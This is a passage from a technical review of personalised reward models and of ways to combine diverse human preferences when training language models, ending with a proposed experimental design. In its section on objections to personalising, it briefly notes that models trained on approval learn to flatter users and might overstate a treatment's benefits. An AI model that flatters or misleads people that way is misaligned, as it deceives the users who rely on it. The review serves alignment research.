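Unlike simulated users, real people don't follow one rule perfectly. A good test would estimate each person's reward from some of their choices and then predict their other choices. Shashidhar and colleagues' experiment with Reddit summaries came close, but it fitted rewards to two groups rather than to individuals, and none of its models did much better than chance. Kang describes the wider evidence as mixed, citing a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones.

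*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met those criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both responses high marks for general quality, but the second scored only about 1.5 out of 5 on the personal criteria. A reward model passes if it rates the first response higher, though the askers never chose between the two.

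Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the responses, achieved the best result in any subject area, 76%. By default, the models are given only the question and the two responses, and nothing about the asker, so the 76% measures how far the personal criteria overlap with what most people would want.

Variational preference learning averaged 65% across the three subject areas, compared with 59% for a single reward trained on the same data. The gain is hard to attribute to knowledge of individual users, because the benchmark has only one question per user and the researchers had to adapt the method to it. PAL, the ideal-point method, scored about 50%.

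Adding a user's past questions directly to the input lowered accuracy. When the researchers trained a model to first turn those questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without history. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the reward model was given the true criteria. The difficulty is working out what a person wants, since reward models apply the criteria well once they have them.

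Ma and colleagues tested whether a benchmark derived from the PRISM dataset could identify useful reward models. They ranked six reward models by their accuracy on it, trained a policy on each, and had another language model judge how well the policies met users' criteria. The accuracy ranking had a correlation of 0.14 with the ranking of the policies. When they used their own benchmark instead, the correlation was 0.37. With only six models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so the result gives no reason to trust small differences in accuracy on such benchmarks.

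In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) started with 550 real conversations between 50 users and a chatbot. Language models extracted facts about each user, human annotators picked the facts that mattered for a new prompt, and five language models each wrote a generic response and a personalised one. Three annotators then compared the two, and in 55% of cases they judged the personalised response no better.

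Reward models trained to predict the annotators' ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3, close to the correlation of 0.33 between one annotator's ratings and another's. Higher correlations should be possible. If the annotators' agreement reflects a shared standard, a perfect model of that standard would have a correlation of about 0.57 with one annotator's ratings and 0.77 with the average of all three.

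However, the annotators were judging on behalf of strangers. Their ratings show how well a model can predict outsiders' opinions of personalisation, but the users might have judged differently. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that users should ideally judge for themselves.

Their study also suggests a reason to distrust simulated users. When asked which facts about a user were relevant to a prompt, language models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did (a kappa of 0.60 against 0.43), but their agreement with the humans was only 0.30. The models marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, while the humans marked about 20%. A group of simulated annotators may therefore be more uniform than a real one and converge on judgments that people don't share.

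The next table puts the gains from personalisation side by side. The figures from Kim and Kim are for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Source of the preferences | Single reward | Personalised | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, two types | Simulated, disputed pairs only | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| Poddar and colleagues, four types | Simulated, agreed pairs removed | 53% | 61% | 8 |
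| Kim and Kim, two types | Simulated | 62.6% | 63.7% | 1 |
| Kim and Kim, four types | Simulated | 57.4% | 62.2% | 5 |
| Kalra and colleagues, reaching, anonymous | Simulated, one target each | 55% | 94% | 39 |
| Ma and colleagues | Responses written to users' criteria | 59% | 65% | 5 |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | 21 real annotators, in two groups | 52% | 53% | 1 |

The large gains come from simulated users with sharply different goals, or from tests that leave out what people agree on. The only row based on real people's choices shows a gain of about one point. That experiment was small and may have failed for other reasons.

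Real people's inconsistency also limits how much personalisation could help. When people judged the same chatbot answers again after three days, they repeated only 68% of their choices. If they were equally consistent on every pair, each person would pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect model of each person would then predict only 80% of their choices. Where a single reward already predicts 65%, personalisation could add at most 15 percentage points.

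## One behaviour for everyone or one for each person

Designers who know each group's reward must still decide how the system should behave. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in three ways, and its designers know how much each answer is worth to each of two groups on a common scale.

| | Detailed | Medium | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the larger group (60%) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility for the smaller group (40%) | 0 | 4 | 10 |
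| Average utility | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Utility for the worse-off group | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Borda count | 51% | 54% | 45% |
| Share who like it best | 60% | 0% | 40% |

A majority vote selects the detailed answer, and average utility selects the concise one. The max-min rule, which makes the worse-off group as well off as possible, selects the medium answer. The Borda count, which the pooled reward follows, also selects the medium answer if people's choices are as noisy as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. If people always chose the answer they preferred, the detailed answer would have the highest Borda count, at 60%. The outcome of ordinary reward learning can therefore depend on how consistently people choose.

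Here max-min protects the majority, who get nothing from the concise answer, although it is usually presented as protection for minorities. A policy can also mix answers. Giving the detailed answer 40% of the time and the medium one 60% gives each group an average of 2.4, the best max-min can achieve.

### The max-min policy

Chakraborty and colleagues train a language model by this rule, using a separate reward for each group. At every step, the program estimates each group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest one. The usual penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

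GPT-4 judged these policies' answers against the starting model's, as it did for the policies trained on pooled rewards. Each cell gives the win rates for the two groups, in the order named. In the 10:1 data, the second group is the minority.

| Groups | Max-min | Pooled reward, 1:1 data | Pooled reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-level, expert-level | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
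| Brief, informative | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Friendly, unfriendly | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The test used only 50 prompts. A win rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 7 percentage points here, so the 95% interval around 60% runs from 46% to 74%. The 15-point gap between 60% and 45% has a margin of error of about 19 points if the two results are independent. Both results used the same prompts, which may narrow the margin somewhat. There may also have been fewer than 50 verdicts, since 57.5% of 50 is not a whole number, whereas 23 wins out of 40 is exactly 57.5%.

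The minority did better under max-min in all three pairs, by an average of 12 points. If the pairs are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the difference from the 10:1 baseline is probably real. But the separate rewards came from 60 simulated users split evenly between the groups, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, the second group's average gain is 4 points, well within the margin of error. The results are weak evidence that max-min training helps more than balanced data would.

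### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The max-min rule also needs a common zero point for the groups' utilities, which choices cannot provide. Adding a constant to all of one group's utilities doesn't change its members' choices, but it can change which group looks worse off. The table applies the rule to the same two groups with different zero points.

| Zero point | Detailed | Medium | Concise | Max-min selects |
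|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's worst answer scores 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Medium |
| The same, plus 5 for the smaller group | 3 | 2 | 0 | Detailed |
| Each group's best answer scores 0 | −10 | −6 | −3 | Concise |

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) warn in *MPO* that if one group's reward is lower than the others' for every response, the max-min policy will depend mostly on that reward. To make the rewards comparable, some researchers subtract each reward's minimum, while others standardise by its mean and standard deviation. Wang and colleagues subtract an amount that makes each group's own best policy score zero after the penalty for departing from the starting model. Max-min then minimises the largest loss to any group compared with having its own policy, much as in the table's last row.

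This version also takes little compute, because the best compromise is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' policies. The designers can train one policy per group and then search only for the weights. Choosing the zero point is still a decision about fairness, because it determines whether a group counts as badly off when it gets little or when it gets much less than it could have had.

The unit of utility is no easier to compare, because the fitted gap between two options also depends on how carefully people answer. Suppose Ruth and Omar want the banana on different shelves and care equally about it, but Omar is distracted and picks his preferred shelf only 73% of the time. His fitted gap is −1 and Ruth's is 3, so the average favours Ruth. Halpern and colleagues mention response times as another possible signal of how strongly people feel, though some people presumably answer faster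 than others even when they feel equally strongly.

### What averaging needs from annotators

Average utility is at least unaffected by the zero point, since adding 5 to one group's utilities raises every option's average by the same amount. Shirali and colleagues favour it because they prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages have this property, which rules out max-min. They recommend weighting people equally, but acknowledge that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. Their proof accepts the Bradley-Terry unit as given, so it does not help with Omar's distraction.

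A single policy can therefore maximise average reward if the designers can learn the average reward gap between options, but anonymous labels don't reveal that gap. Shirali and colleagues study how much information about annotators would be enough for direct methods such as direct preference optimisation.

With two labels from each person, they can estimate how much the reward gap varies between people and use it to correct the predicted share of votes:

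P(a over b) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ σ''(average gap) × (variance of the gap)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and σ'' is its second derivative, which measures how the curve bends. The correction works when annotators differ mildly. If half of them have a gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 1.5, the formula gives 72.0%, which is correct, while the average gap alone gives 73.1%. But the correction can fail badly when groups have opposed preferences. If 60% have a gap of 3 and 40% have a gap of −3, the formula gives 36%, although 59% of votes go to option a.

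If every type of person labels every pair, there is an exact method that uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose there are two equally large types, with gaps of 3 and −1.

- Both choose a with probability 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256.
- Both choose b with probability 0.047 × 0.731 = 0.035.

The ratio is 7.4, or e². Dividing the exponent by the number of types gives 1, the correct average gap. This works because the odds of a unanimous vote for *a* are the product of each type's odds, so the exponent is the sum of their gaps.

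However, the types agree on only 29% of such pairs, and the method discards the rest. With five types at 3 and five at −3, they would agree on fewer than one in a million pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, direct training must ignore pairs with disagreement to be *consistent*, meaning that it finds the best policy given unlimited data. Their proof covers any loss function that depends on the responses only through the policy's probabilities.

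They tested the exact method on an 8-billion-parameter language model with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Ordinary direct training ranked responses in line with the average reward in 67.4% of test cases, and training on unanimous labels raised this to 71.7%. To get those labels, however, they resampled the simulated annotators' choices on each pair until everyone agreed. The comparison doesn't count the discarded answers, which a project with real annotators would have to pay for.

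Learning a separate reward for each type avoids the dilemma. The designers can average the rewards, use the average to relabel the data, and then train the policy directly. This uses every label but requires training and storing several reward models.

### How much average utility a policy can lose

A project with only anonymous labels can still limit its losses. Gölz and colleagues compare ordinary reward learning with Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies instead of assigning scores to responses. Each policy produces a response, and its payoff is the share of people who prefer that response to the other. The goal is a policy that no rival can beat on average. If majorities prefer response a to b, b to c and c to a, that policy mixes all three.

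A policy that gets at least half the votes against any rival also gets at least half against the policy with the highest average utility. Under the Bradley-Terry model, vote share can differ only by a limited amount from a linear function of utility, so half the votes guarantees a certain fraction of that highest average. When utilities range from 0 to 5 in reward units, the guaranteed fraction is 39%, compared with 16% for a pooled reward, and no method can guarantee more from one comparison per person. Unlike the pooled reward's guarantee, this one still holds when the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting model, provided it is compared with the best policy at the same distance from that model.

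In the opening example, the Nash policy always gives the medium answer, which wins 55% of votes against the detailed answer and 53% against the concise one. Its average utility is 2.8, or 70% of the best possible.

These guarantees apply to the population as a whole. If 60% of people always choose the detailed answer and 40% never do, the Nash policy gives everyone the detailed answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the welfare guarantee does not extend to subgroups, and asks whether one system could meet it for many overlapping groups at once. This is possible in principle when the system has information about each user, such as their custom instructions, and can vary its behaviour accordingly.

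### Why annotators might misreport

When one policy serves everyone, annotators can gain by exaggerating. In the opening example, the larger group's utility for the detailed answer is only 1 higher than for the medium one, so its members would choose the detailed answer 73% of the time if they were honest. If they choose it every time, they appear to prefer it much more strongly than they do. If the group's fitted utilities were ten times the true ones, the detailed answer would have the highest average utility.

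Under max-min, the smaller group benefits from a different lie. If it claims a utility of −1 for both the detailed and the medium answer, the rule selects the concise answer, and the group gets 10 instead of 4.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by answering as if they had a different reward. They prove that neither the max-min method of Chakraborty and colleagues nor a method that maximises average welfare is strategyproof. In the worst case for the second method, one dishonest annotator can reduce average welfare almost to zero by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

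Removing every incentive for annotators to misreport their preferences can greatly reduce average welfare. With k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best average welfare in the worst case, or 2.5% for a team of 40. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which shows that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can lead to very low average welfare.

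Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the annotators' reward weights for each feature. Suppose three people weight length at 1, 2 and 9. If the third claims 90 instead, the mean jumps from 4 to 31, but the median stays at 2. Under further assumptions, including that a policy can adjust each feature independently, annotators have little to gain from lying. But the median works poorly when annotators are divided. If 60% of people have a weight of 3 and 40% have a weight of −3, the median is 3 and the minority has no influence.

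An alternative is to charge annotators in a way that makes honest reporting each one's best strategy, as Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical. Before deploying a method, designers could also search for lies that would benefit an annotator. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes how such searches in learned auctions can miss the lie that helps a bidder most and make a mechanism look safer than it is.

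All this concerns what annotators could gain by steering the model, not how often they try to. A contractor paid to label answers has little reason to do it, but members of a political movement who rate a public chatbot have more.

### The case for personalising

Giving each group its own favourite answer avoids most of these problems. In the opening example, the larger group gets 3 and the smaller group gets 10, for an average of 5.8, compared with 4 for the best single answer. Nobody has to compare utilities between people, because one group can gain without another losing. Users also have less reason to lie, since misreporting mostly worsens their own results. The benefit depends on how well the system can infer a person's reward from a few answers.

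One objection is that a system should not serve every preference. Park and colleagues contrast asking which smartphone company is the biggest with asking which is the best at making phones. A person's brand loyalty may reasonably affect the answer to the second question but not the first. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that many widely shared preferences are harmful. Where bribery is normal, for example, fitting a model to local preferences would push it towards helping users arrange bribes.

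Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed minimum standard: a system should solve the user's problem competently, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that, it can adapt its language, conventions and handling of legitimate trade-offs. Researchers who favour pluralistic alignment, which aims to represent diverse values, can accept much of this. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that the leading pluralistic frameworks already allow for constraints, but complain that the field treats them as secondary.

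A floor narrows the disagreement about values but does not remove it, and the harder question is who sets the floor. Accuracy can be checked against events, but laws differ between countries, and some require misleading omissions or even false statements. Kazeev and Phan would let a system omit what the law forbids, ideally disclosing the omission, but not assert falsehoods. They conclude that if a government requires false assertions, the developer must either obey or leave the market.

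Another objection is that people's choices may not reflect their interests. People say they want accurate answers, but they tend to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, and models trained on their approval learn to flatter. A personalised model could learn what kind of flattery works on each person. Halpern and colleagues also report calls to limit personalisation because it may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

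A reward pooled across people is also learned from their approval, so flattery is a problem for preference data in general, though personalising may make it worse. Kazeev and Phan discuss a proposal to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They consider this only a partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs still influence their answers. They would rather judge advice by its results, such as whether a business survives. But judging by results alone is not safe either, since a system might learn to overstate a treatment's benefits because this makes patients stick to it. They therefore require the system to be honest, rather than letting it weigh honesty against other goals.

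Finally, some decisions need a single answer. If Ruth and Omar share a kitchen, the robot can put the banana on only one shelf, however well it knows them both. A published safety policy also has to be the same for everyone. Work on pluralistic alignment offers several responses, which suit different cases.

- *Show several answers.* A chatbot asked about a moral dispute can set out the range of reasonable views. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of acceptable opinion.
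- *Look for agreement.* Some systems draft statements that people with opposing views can all accept.
- *Match the population.* Under distributional pluralism, the system gives each answer as often as people in the population would favour it.
- *Let the user choose.* Steerable pluralism allows a user to select a perspective, which works only if the choice affects nobody else.

Halpern and colleagues suggest that sampling from several policies keeps answers varied over repeated use, which is valuable in creative work. Elsewhere, sampling can be a poor compromise. In the opening example, giving the detailed answer 60% of the time and the concise one 40% of the time yields 1.8 for the larger group and 4 for the smaller group. Always giving the medium answer yields 2 and 4, which is better for the larger group and no worse for the smaller one.

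## Designing an experiment on crowd preferences with several modes

Before choosing between a compromise and personalised behaviour, designers need to know that people differ and that their reward model represents the differences. The crowd test of PreferenceEKF could not show either, because every method scored poorly and the labels had no annotator IDs. A better experiment would collect data that can distinguish between the possible reasons for a poor score.

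### Five explanations for a poor score

When a reward model predicts a crowd's choices badly, there are at least five possible explanations.

- *Distinct groups.* The crowd contains clusters of people with different rewards.
- *A continuum.* People have different rewards, but no gaps separate them into clusters.
- *Noise.* Everyone has the same reward and answers inconsistently.
- *Missing inputs.* People judge something that the model does not receive, such as how hard a robot's motors work.
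- *Too little data.* The model could represent the crowd's reward but has not seen enough labels.

The list includes the continuum because it occurs in real judgments. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed ratings of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes by about 20,000 people. He compared a model with no individual differences, models that let people weigh shared criteria more or less heavily, and models that also let them reverse a criterion. Allowing reversals barely improved predictions for faces but did improve them for artworks, where 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population on a scale from abstract to figurative. But the weights ran continuously from one side to the other, with no separate minority. People agreed least about jokes, yet allowing reversals barely improved predictions there, so low agreement alone is not evidence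 of opposed groups.

The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | How often people repeat their own answers | Fitting one person's labels instead of as many pooled labels | Adding pooled labels | Adding inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct groups | Much more often than they agree with others | Predicts that person better | Little gain | Little gain |
| A continuum | Much more often than they agree with others | Predicts that person better | Little gain | Little gain |
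| Noise | About as often as they agree with others | No gain | Gain up to a low ceiling | Little gain |
| Missing inputs | Often, and they agree with others about as often | No gain | Little gain | Clear gain |
| Too little data | Often, and they agree with others about as often | No gain | Clear gain | Little gain |

The first two rows are identical, so distinguishing separate groups from a continuum requires a further comparison between models. Several explanations can also hold at once. For example, a crowd may contain two groups and some careless members, while the reward model's input omits the motors. The experiment should then estimate how much error each one causes.

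### Stage one: simulated annotators

The experiment should start with simulated crowds, because researchers then know why the annotators disagree. It should compare a crowd that has two groups with different preferences to a crowd that has one group, and annotators must disagree with each other equally often in both. Otherwise, the crowd with two groups will usually disagree more, and a method could fail on it just because its labels are harder to predict.

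If 70% of people always choose one option and 30% always choose the other, two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Two people also agree 58% of the time in a crowd that shares one preference but reverses 30% of its answers at random. Mixtures of differing preferences and random reversals can produce the same figure.

| Share in the larger group | Answers reversed at random | Two people agree | One person repeats an answer | Best accuracy, group known | Best log-likelihood, group known |
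|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 58% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 80% | 17% | 58% | 72% | 83% | −0.451 |
| 90% | 25% | 58% | 62.5% | 75% | −0.562 |
| 100% | 30% | 58% | 58% | 70% | −0.611 |

A pooled reward can reach at most 70% accuracy and a log-likelihood of −0.611 in every row, so its score gives no clue to which crowd produced the labels. The value of knowing the person, by contrast, falls from 30 percentage points to zero. Barreto and colleagues give a general formula for this value. If a system must pick one of two responses, and p is a person's probability of preferring the first, then

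gain from knowing the person = average of max(p, 1 − p) − max(average p, 1 − average p)

In the second row this is 0.83 − 0.70 = 0.13.

A method passes stage one if it approaches the best scores in the top row and finds a single group in the bottom row. The bottom row matters as much as the top one because a flexible model may sort people who give noisy answers into groups that do not exist.

The two crowds must have the same level of agreement on each pair, not only on average. Suppose one crowd contains two groups that agree on half of the pairs, and overall agreement between two people is 79%. Reversing 12% of a united crowd's answers would also give 79%, but that crowd would disagree mildly on every pair, while the divided crowd would be unanimous on half the pairs and split on the rest. Reversing 30% of the united crowd's answers on the contested pairs, and none on the others, would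 match the crowds on each pair.

Researchers should vary the group ratio and the noise separately, for example by testing ratios of 50/50, 70/30 and 90/10 with reversal rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Comparing the 12 combinations shows whether a method misses a minority because the group is small or because its answers are noisy. Chhan and colleagues varied the noise realistically, with simulated annotators who could be shortsighted, choose at random between similar clips, or make accidental errors. Their error rates were close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study had observed in people. But both of their crowds with a minority had the same group ratio, 73% to 27%.

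The experiment also needs to vary the form of the noise. Slips occur at the same rate on easy and hard questions, whereas Bradley-Terry errors become rarer as the reward gap grows. A method designed for one pattern may wrongly detect a second group when the errors follow the other.

The same simulation can reproduce the conditions behind the remaining explanations. Hiding one feature from the reward model creates missing inputs, and cutting the labels from 2,000 to 68 matches the amount of data in PreferenceEKF. If a method's score looks the same in all these conditions, the score cannot show why the method fails on real labels.

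### Stage two: existing labels with annotator IDs

The next stage reuses preferences from real people. The Community Alignment dataset and the comparisons of Reddit summaries both include annotator IDs. Community Alignment has a median of 67 comparisons per person.

The main test compares two reward models on one person's answers. If someone has given 67 answers, researchers can fit the first model to 40 of them and keep 27 for testing. They then fit a second model of the same kind to 40 answers from 40 other people, on similar prompts, and test it on the same 27. If the model fitted to the person's own answers predicts better, something about the person persists from question to question. Repeating the test with 5, 10 and 20 answers shows how many are needed for the advantage to appear.

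Forty labels are too few to fit a whole reward model, so both versions should start from a reward trained on other people's labels and adjust only a few weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compares a method of this kind with a single pooled reward and with a separate model for each user. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the method beat the pooled reward by 10% to 15% on a measure of how well a model ranks responses, while the separate models did poorly.

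With far more data, separate models become competitive with shared ones. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight ways of learning preferences on three datasets with tens of thousands of labels or more. Learning a separate reward for each person came second overall, and the best shared method improved on it by at most 6%. On the Reddit summaries, where the study used the five annotators with the most labels, nearly all the methods performed about equally well. The majority's choice already matched each annotator's between 81% and 87% of the time, which left little to gain from personalization.

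Dong and colleagues call the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and people's consistency with themselves the "room for personalization". For the Reddit annotators, they could measure only the model's accuracy, because nobody had asked those annotators the same question twice. The other two datasets came from simulated users who were perfectly consistent.

### Shuffling the identities

A personalised model may beat a pooled one because it has more parameters or trained for longer. To check, researchers can shuffle the annotator identities and retrain the model. Any gain that came from modelling individual annotators should then disappear.

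The cleanest shuffle handles each question separately, randomly reassigning its answers among the people who answered it. Each question keeps its split and each person keeps the same list of questions, but the answers listed under one person now come from different people. In the crowd with two consistent groups of 70% and 30%, ten real answers from someone are enough to predict their next ten perfectly. After the shuffle, no method can predict answers with more than 70% accuracy. In the crowd with one group and 30% noise, the limit is 70% both before and after the shuffle.

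This shuffle needs several people to answer each question. If everyone answered different questions, researchers can only swap one person's whole history for another's, which also changes the topics. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested such swaps on a language model that categorizes news articles using the user's earlier articles. Replacing the user's history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, but a similar user's history lowered it by only 3.6. A synthetic history, assembled from other people's articles to match the original's categories and content, lowered it by 0.9. Most of the accuracy lost in the random swap may therefore have come from the change of topic.

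Whether the swap happens before or after training also matters. A model that has learned to rely on a history does badly when it gets none, so removing the history only at test time can exaggerate how much it helps. When Romanova and colleagues hid the history from such a model, the history appeared to be worth 4.8 points, but the gain shrank to 2.3 points when they trained a separate model without histories. Retraining is therefore the better way to measure how much identities help, since shuffling them only at test time shows how much the model depends on them.

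The number of shuffles needed depends on their purpose. In a test of recommender systems, *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) reports that averaging over five shuffles gave results within 0.11 percentage points of averaging over twenty. A significance test at the 5% level requires at least 19 shuffles, because with 19 the real result has a one-in-twenty chance of ranking first by luck.

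The results may differ between kinds of user, and an average over all users would hide any such difference. For a benchmark of chatbot conversations, *UXBench Pro* (2026) estimates that a genuine match between user and profile explains 66% of the effect of adding a profile when users are expressive, but 34% when they are silent.

If the personalised model shows no gain, people's preferences may be alike, or there may be too little data to detect the differences. Higashi used a simulation to check for this. For one set of face judgments, allowing reversals improved the correlation between predicted and actual judgments by only 0.002, which was not significant. Higashi then simulated people who did reverse some criteria and whose answers were as unreliable as the real ones. The same analysis detected an improvement of 0.009, so it would probably have detected a similar effect in the real data.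 An experiment on crowd preferences can do the same by simulating two groups with different preferences, with as many answers per person as in the real dataset, and checking whether the method finds them.

If the gain survives this scrutiny but disappears under the shuffle, then people differ persistently, but they do not necessarily form groups. The same result would appear if some people habitually picked the left-hand response.

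### Stage three: new labels with repeats

Existing datasets rarely repeat a question, so the last stage collects new answers. A reasonable design has 400 people.

| Part | Answers per person | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared questions, the same for everyone | 40 | 16,000 | Comparing people and shuffling their answers |
| Private questions, different for each person | 40 | 16,000 | Teaching the reward model about varied prompts |
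| Repeats, half shared and half private | 10 | 4,000 | Measuring noise |

Fitting uses 50 of each person's 80 first answers, and testing uses the other 30, which cover 15 shared and 15 private questions. The shared test questions must be the same for everyone, because otherwise the model could learn the crowd's split on a test question from other people's answers to it.

The shared questions should concentrate on one or two criteria that proved divisive in stage two. Suppose one group chooses the longer response 60% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 40% of the time. A plot of each person's share of longer choices will show two peaks only if everyone has answered more than about 24 questions on length. Forty shared questions are therefore enough for one such criterion but not for five.

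#### The ceiling from repeated answers

Repeat agreement sets a ceiling for any model, as it did for the chatbot answers that people repeated 68% of the time. If R is the repeat agreement and p is the probability that a person gives their usual answer, then R = p² + (1 − p)², and so

p = (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2

Repeat agreement of 82% implies that a person gives their usual answer 90% of the time, so the ceiling is 90% accuracy and a log-likelihood of −0.325.

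That calculation assumes people are equally consistent on every question. At the other extreme, they might always give the same answer to 64% of questions and choose at random on the other 36%. They would still repeat 82% of their answers, but the best possible accuracy would be 82% and the best log-likelihood would be −0.25. The true ceiling lies between these extremes. In this design, fifty people repeat each shared question, which is enough to estimate roughly how consistency varies and narrow that range.

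Repeat comparisons should come at least three days after the originals, with the responses in the opposite order. Cheaper substitutes are hard to interpret. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that the same person gave on pairs of similar prompts in PRISM. The median annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more on over half of these pairs. But replies to similar prompts can differ in quality, so some of these differences may be real preferences.

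#### How many people

The number of people depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of Δ at the 5% level, the experiment needs about

N = 7.84 × (s² + d/m) / Δ²

people. Here s is the standard deviation of the true gain from one person to another, d is the share of test questions on which the personalised and pooled models pick different winners, and m is the number of test answers per person. Suppose s is 8 percentage points, d is 20% and m is 30. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 41 people.

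Forty-one people would be enough if only the average mattered. But if the smallest group of interest makes up 10% of the crowd, finding 41 of its members takes about 410 people, hence the figure of 400. Over the whole crowd, 400 people are enough to detect a gain of 1.6 points. The values of s and d are guesses that stage two should improve. When each person gives 30 test answers, adding people helps more than adding questions, because even unlimited questions would not remove the variation between people.

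Measuring repeat agreement takes fewer people. If repeat agreement is about 82% and varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, 4,000 repeats are enough to estimate it to within about 1.5 points for the crowd and 5 points for a group of 40 people.

Some answers will be unusable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 main judgments because of incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. At that rate, a study should recruit about 480 people. Its exclusion rules should screen out people for inattention rather than for their tastes. The expert-agreement filter that Yuan and colleagues used could remove people with minority preferences along with careless workers. Researchers must also set the rules in advance, since dropping inconsistent people raises the apparent ceiling.

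Even a large sample represents only the population it came from. Higashi found an opposed tail for artworks, but it was much smaller when other people rated the same works.

#### Returning to the robots

To find out why PreferenceEKF failed on crowd labels, researchers could ask people to judge clips of one of the same robots without the detailed rules that Uni-RLHF's annotators followed. Each person would give 68 labels for fitting, the number PreferenceEKF used before, plus answers for testing and answers to repeated questions. Researchers would then fit PreferenceEKF once to each person's 68 labels and once to 68 labels drawn from the whole crowd.

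Suppose the crowd splits 60/40 on every pair, and people give the same answer 82% of the time when asked again. No pooled model could score above −0.673, while a model of one person could approach −0.325. If the single-person models do well and the pooled models do not, differences between people are the likely cause. If both do badly, the cause is more likely to be noise, missing inputs or too little data. Low repeat agreement would suggest noise. Giving the reward model the robot's actions would test for missing inputs, and adding labels would test for too little data.

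To test active learning, the experiment needs a live version in which the program chooses the questions. Half the people would receive active questions and half random ones. If using a crowd's labels removed the benefit of active questions, the three methods that showed this benefit on synthetic labels should show it again on one person's labels.

### Baselines and measures

The essential baseline is one pooled reward with the same number of parameters as the personalised model, trained on the same labels, because a bigger network can score higher without representing anyone's preferences, as the robot reward model with four experts did. The other baselines are a separate reward for each person and the personalised model retrained with shuffled identities. The experiment should also compare a mixture of groups with a continuous model. If two groups predict new people's choices as well as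 the continuous model does, and the plot of people's choices has two peaks, the evidence for distinct groups is strong.

All of these models should be tested on people whose answers were not used in training. Higashi split the raters into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been tested on. With 400 people, each round trains on 18,000 answers from 360 people, and each person is treated as a new user once.

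**Log-likelihood per person.** To make scores comparable, researchers can place each one between chance and the ceiling:

share of the possible gain = (score + 0.693) / (ceiling + 0.693)

With a ceiling of −0.325, a score of −0.56 achieves 36% of the possible gain and a score of −0.45 achieves 66%. The average should give each person equal weight, so that people who gave many labels do not dominate it.

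**Accuracy for the worst-served group.** Researchers should identify the worst-served group from the answers used for fitting, then measure the model's accuracy for that group on the test answers. Choosing the group by its test scores would be misleading. If a model were 80% accurate for everybody and each person gave 30 test answers, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 67% by chance. In a study by Dong and colleagues, one of eight simulated users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A pooled reward predicted this user's choices poorly, a separate reward predicted them well, and the method with the best average accuracy fell in between.

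**Calibration.** A model is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Zhou and Biyik measured calibration on synthetic labels with expected calibration error and the Brier score. Expected calibration error is computed by sorting predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the answer, counted as 1 or 0. With a crowd, both should be calculated separately for each group. A pooled reward that predicts 70% on every pair is perfectly calibrated for a crowd split 70/30, although nobody in the crowd chooses that option 70% of the time.

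To find how many questions a new person needs to answer, the experiment should test the model with 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 of that person's answers. A useful summary is the number of answers at which the model reaches most of its final gain. Higashi's model needed 10 to 20 judgments. Dong and colleagues started at 30, which is already a lot to ask of a new chatbot user.

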